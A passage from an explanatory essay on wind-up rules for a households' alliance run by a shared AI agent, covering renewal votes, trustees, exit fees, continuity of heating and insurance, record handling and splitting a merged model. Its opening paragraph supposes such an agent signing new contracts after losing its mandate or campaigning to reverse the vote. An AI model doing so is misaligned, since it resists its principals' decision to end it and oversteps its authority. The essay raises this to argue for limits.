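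Companies have less freedom. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Corporations and Associations Act*, a company dissolved for neglecting its legal duties may do only what is needed to wind up its business and notify people with claims against it. This is the better model for a common agent, because an agent with full powers for another year could sign new contracts after the households refused to renew its mandate, or spend the year campaigning to reverse the vote.

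The first 90 days could also serve as a grace period, as in Medicaid, during which the outside body would contact the 3,000 silent households. Since repeated attempts make renewal easier to win, the alliance should get only one such chance, and only if most of those who voted said yes. Silent households should be able to vote yes or no, and households that already voted should be able to change their vote.

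Outsiders need to know who will keep the alliance's promises if it lapses. In Texas, an abolished agency's contracts and bonds remain valid, and the governor names another agency to carry them out. An alliance has no governor to do this, so its founding terms should name a trustee. Suppliers would then have less reason to charge more as the end of a term approached.

Members that leave on their own can also shift costs onto those that stay. If the alliance owes a supplier a fixed 1 million euros, each of the 10,000 households owes 100 euros. If 3,600 leave without paying, the other 6,400 owe about 156 euros each, which gives more of them a reason to leave. Intelsat dealt with this by charging a departing country for future costs under contracts signed before it gave notice. The households could copy this rule, but they would need to cap the charge and state it clearly before the vote, because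 a large exit fee can make people renew out of fear.

Essential services should continue whether or not households renew the alliance. When nearly 30 British energy suppliers failed in 2021 and 2022, their customers kept their gas and electricity, mostly because the regulator moved them to other suppliers. An alliance that runs heating or insurance could choose a default provider in advance and set its expiry date outside winter.

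| What the alliance holds | When the vote fails | By the end of the wind-up |
|---|---|---|
| Power to sign new contracts | Stops, except for emergency repairs and supplies | Ends |
| Existing supply contracts | Continue under the trustee | End or pass to individual households |
| Heating and insurance | Continue unchanged | Pass to the default provider |
| Household records | Each household gets a usable copy | The alliance deletes its own copies |
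| Shared batteries | Keep running | The trustee sells them or hires a firm to run them |

Records need more care than the table suggests. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes (*C.R.S. Section 24-80-105*), the state archivist reviews a closed agency's records and either disposes of them or moves them to another department. If another agency takes over the work, it gets the relevant records. That makes sense for public files, but in an alliance it could give a renamed successor everything it needs to start again. Each household should decide whether a new agent gets its records.

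A merged agent is even harder to divide. If the delegates have trained one model on everyone's purchases, no household can take out its own part. Deleting the model would protect privacy but destroy something all the members paid for, and selling it would pass on what it had learned about them. The founders could avoid much of this by having the merged agent keep each household's preferences and history in a separate file that other agents can read. They have to arrange this before the merger, while every household still has its own delegate to go back to.
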